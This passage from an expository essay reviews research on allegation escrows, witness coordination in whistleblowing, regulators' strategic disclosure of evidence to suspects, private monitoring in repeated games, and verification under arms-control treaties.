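About three quarters of the reports in the escrow never find a match. With a threshold of three, this rises to 97 percent, and investigations become slightly less likely than they would be without an escrow. The escrow also makes investigations slightly less likely if most victims would have complained anyway. When Ayres and Unkovic raise the share of direct complaints from 10 to 70 percent, the average chance of an investigation is 93.8 percent with the escrow and 94.6 percent without it.

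The simulation shows when an escrow could help, but it doesn't measure how much a real one would. Ayres and Unkovic chose its inputs by informally asking professors and students, and the model leaves out false reports.

Offenders may also adapt to the way courts combine accusations. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) studies witnesses who risk retaliation. Suppose the punishment is severe and a court convicts when it is likely enough that the defendant committed at least one offense, without having to say which. Potential offenders then behave so that a witness who has seen an offense thinks it less likely that others have seen one too. Reports become uninformative and offenses become frequent. In the model, judging each accusation separately avoids this. A milder punishment would too, as Pei and Strulovici also suggest in *Strategic Abuse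 and Accuser Credibility* (2019). An authority that receives several reports from an escrow therefore still has to decide whether to judge them separately.

### Escrows without a single trusted agent

The accused has good reason to pressure the agent, especially if both work for the same organization. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) proposes dividing the agent's role among several independent parties. Each holds only a share of the encrypted information, and a majority of them must cooperate to reveal a report or its author.

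Their system lets each accuser choose her own threshold, the smallest group of accusers, including herself, in which she will come forward. Suppose three people accuse the same official, with thresholds of two, three and five. None of the reports goes forward, because the person with a threshold of five would not accept a group of three, and the person with a threshold of three would not accept a group of two. If a fourth person files with a threshold of three, the reports with thresholds of two, three and three go forward together, and the one with a threshold of five stays secret.

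Even when reports are encrypted, the accused can file a fake report against himself to find out whether others have reported him. Arun and colleagues therefore tie each report to a verified identity, which the authority learns when it receives the report. A fake report can uncover only reports that would reach the authority along with it, so whoever files it risks exposure. That risk deters only people who fear the law or bad publicity. The parties also file meaningless reports at random times, so that the accused cannot guess from the timing who has filed.

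Arun and colleagues report that by about 2018, 13 universities with more than 100,000 students were using Project Callisto, an escrow for sexual assault reports with a threshold of two. Survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report the crime as those who did not. The escrow may not have caused this difference, since people who were already thinking about reporting were probably more likely to visit the site.

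In a similar proposal, *SeCritMass* (2024), victims send encrypted testimony directly to an authority such as a public prosecutor, who can decrypt it only once enough people have signed.

Cashman applies the same idea to public statements. For example, a letter might become public only when 200 faculty members have signed it, so a failed attempt would reveal no names. He compares this with speaking openly in a model where people speak only if conditions are favorable enough. In his example, the required level is 0.618 with the conditional letter and 0.643 without it, so the letter helps only a little. The letter also needs a core of people who will sign whatever others do, and it can fail if some people sign in bad faith and withdraw as soon as their names appear.

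Publishing the names may also make the signers' support common knowledge, depending on who sees the list and how they communicate. Cashman's comparison leaves this effect out. Forwarding reports privately to a prosecutor does less to create common knowledge, because the prosecutor knows what the accusers say but the accusers may not know who the others are.

### Colleagues who believe a report but do not support it

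A report can reach management and still fail because nobody supports it. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models this problem in British public hospitals. One employee reports a violation, her colleagues decide whether to support her, and management decides whether to accept the report. Colleagues who testify may draw attention to their own conduct, so they may stay silent even if they believe her.

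In the model, a colleague supports the report only if the violation seems severe enough. Management requires support from a share s of colleagues before it accepts a report.

```
   required severity  =  [ cost of supporting
                           + expected harm from scrutiny of one's own conduct
                           + s/(1 − s) × advantage of silence if management rejects the report ]
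                         ÷ benefit of having supported an accepted report, per unit of severity
```

If management requires the support of half the colleagues, s/(1 − s) is 1. If it requires four fifths, this factor is 4, so the risk of backing a failed report counts four times as much. Protecting the original reporter from dismissal changes none of these terms, so it may lead to more reports without making colleagues more willing to support them.

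An amnesty for colleagues who testify would remove the second term. Ercole bases this proposal on leniency programs for cartels, which spare a member who gives evidence against the others. He did not estimate the model's quantities from hospital data, so the model is a possible explanation for repeated failures rather than a measurement of their causes.

Ercole also argues that behavior could change abruptly if it became common knowledge that colleagues who stayed silent, or who built a false case against the reporter, would later suffer serious consequences. Common knowledge plausibly matters for supporting a report, because a colleague's risk depends on how many others will support it. It seems unnecessary for preventing false cases. If a colleague would lose more than she gained by building one, whatever the others did, she would only have to know her own risk.

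### A regulator that informs one suspect

Sometimes the people who know most about a violation are those who committed it. Kapon (2023), in *Persuasion in Evidentiary Mechanisms*, asks how a regulator that has some evidence of its own should reveal it to get violators to confess.

Suppose, as in his main example, that two managers, Dora and Emil, are hiding a violation. The regulator's evidence is strong only if two fair coins both show heads. Each manager chooses whether to inform. The table shows Dora's payoffs, and Emil's are the same with the roles reversed.

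| | Emil stays silent | Emil informs |
|---|---|---|
| **Dora stays silent** | −1 if the evidence is strong, 2 if it is weak | −2 |
| **Dora informs** | 1 | 0 |

Each manager wants to inform if the other does, but always prefers the other to stay silent. Kapon assumes the worst case for the regulator, in which both managers stay silent whenever that is an equilibrium.

If the regulator shows both managers both coins, they inform only when the evidence is strong, which happens a quarter of the time. A vaguer public statement can make them inform more often. If the managers think the evidence is strong with probability q, joint silence is worth 2 − 3q to each, so it stops being an equilibrium when q exceeds 1/3. Because the evidence is strong only a quarter of the time, a public policy can raise q above 1/3 only in fewer than three quarters of cases.

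The regulator can make both managers inform every time by showing Dora the first coin and Emil nothing, provided that both know it is doing this:

- If Dora sees heads, the evidence is strong with probability 1/2. Staying silent is worth at most 0.5 to her on average, while informing is worth 1 if Emil stays silent. If he informs, she also does better by informing. She therefore informs whatever he does.
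- Emil knows that Dora sees heads half the time and then informs. Even if she stays silent after tails, silence is worth only 0 to him on average, while informing is worth 0.5. He therefore informs.
- If Dora sees tails, she knows that the evidence is weak. But she also knows that Emil will inform, so she informs too.

The managers cannot undo this by talking. After tails, Dora would like to tell Emil that the evidence is weak. But she would also want him to believe that after heads, so he has no reason to trust her.

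Showing Emil the second coin as well would spoil the plan. Each manager would then have something useful to tell the other, and an intermediary who heard from both could arrange for them to inform only when both coins showed heads, so the regulator would again get information in only a quarter of cases.

In the electronic mail game, doubts about what the other inspector knew spread from one case to the next and prevented a useful joint action. The regulator uses similar reasoning to break up a harmful joint action, so it benefits from not making its evidence common knowledge. Kapon proves that, for a broad class of payoffs, the regulator can do as well when the suspects can talk as when they cannot. His model assumes that the regulator can commit to a disclosure policy in advance and that the suspects understand that policy.

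### When observers also have to punish

In many long-term relationships, the observers are also the people who must follow the rule and punish anyone who breaks it. Economists study these relationships as repeated games. If each player receives different, imperfect signals about what the others did, the game has private monitoring.

Suppose Ada and Ben must each do a share of the inspections every month. Each would rather skip the work, but both are better off if both do it than if neither does. Each plans to keep working until they see evidence that the other has skipped, and then to stop. Every month, each gets one private sign of whether the other worked, and that sign is wrong a tenth of the time.

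If both saw the same sign, the plan could work. After a bad sign, each would expect the other to stop, so neither would want to continue alone. With private signs, the threat to stop is no longer credible. Suppose Ben follows the plan in January, but Ada gets a bad sign. Since the plan requires him to work in January, she concludes that the sign is wrong. If their errors are independent, she also learns nothing from her sign about what Ben saw, so she expects the same behavior from him in February as after a good sign. If she strictly prefers to keep working after a good sign, she also prefers it after a bad one and does not punish him. If Ben knows this, he has no reason to work in January.

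If Ada and Ben announce their signs at a monthly meeting, their announcements become common knowledge, even if what they saw does not, so they can stop working at the same time. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) shows how such communication can resolve the confusion that private signals cause.

The players still need a reason to tell the truth. If Ada's report of a bad sign makes both her and Ben stop working, it hurts her too, so she may prefer to hide it. With at least three players, the group can base Ben's punishment on the others' reports about him and ensure that no player's payoff depends on her own reports, so nobody gains by lying.

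Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, shows that delaying reports can also help. Even if Ben always works, there is a 72 percent chance of at least one bad sign in twelve months. If the inspectors compare notes only at the end of the year and punish him for five or more bad signs, the chance of punishing him by mistake falls to about 0.4 percent. Ben also does not learn his record during the year, so he cannot find out in December that it is clean and relax. The penalty must be large enough to deter him from skipping even one month, since a single extra bad sign would rarely bring the total to five.

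Players may also have to learn facts about their situation, such as how much each gains from cooperation. Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020), in *Common Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, show that patient players can usually still cooperate when they learn such facts only from noisy private signals. In the equilibria they construct, the players commonly learn the facts, which means that the facts become nearly common knowledge.

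### Arms control

States that sign an arms control treaty are in a similar position. Each has to obey the treaty, watch the others and decide how to respond to a violation. They may share the evidence they collect or keep it to themselves.

The organization set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a network of stations that monitor the ground, oceans and atmosphere for explosions and collect radioactive particles and gases. A center in Vienna receives the data and makes them available to all member states. Each government therefore knows that the others can examine the same data.

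This does not make a violation common knowledge. A small explosion may leave only an ambiguous signal, and the organization leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Governments may disagree, or may not know what the others have concluded. The treaty would allow on-site inspections to settle doubts, but it has not entered into force. Even if it did, at least 30 of the 51 members of the organization's executive council would have to approve each inspection.

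States also have their own satellites, intercepted messages and informants. These may reveal violations that the shared network misses, but other governments usually cannot tell what a state has seen. The treaty lets a state use its own technical evidence to request an inspection, as long as it obtained the evidence legally under international law. But to persuade the others, the state may have to reveal how it got the evidence.

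Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, study this problem in the case of nuclear weapons programs. A government may stay silent about a violation it is sure of, because publishing its intelligence could help the violator find an informant or hide from a satellite. It can instead give its evidence to an international agency that can keep it secret. Like an allegation escrow, the agency protects the source, but other states then have to rely on the agency's judgment instead of examining the evidence themselves.

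Disclosure could weaken the treaty even if it posed no risk to sources. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson argue that publicizing violations can make other states doubt that their rivals are complying. A state that would have obeyed the rule if it expected others to may then start breaking it too. If a violation became common knowledge, each state would also know that its rivals had the same reason for doubt. Secrecy is not always better, however, because states cannot jointly punish a violation that nobody mentions.

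In his article *After Detection—What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that being able to detect a treaty violation does not deter a government that expects no serious response. The injured states may disagree about the evidence, fear the consequences of a confrontation or hope that the violator will stop. A treaty therefore needs a credible plan for responding to violations as well as a way to detect them.

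The 1993 dispute over North Korea's nuclear program illustrates his concern. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. At a closed meeting in February, the agency's board saw American satellite images of two suspected nuclear waste sites and called for access to them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United Nations Security Council called on it to cooperate but did not impose sanctions. Despite their evidence, neither the agency nor the United States could make North Korea open the sites.
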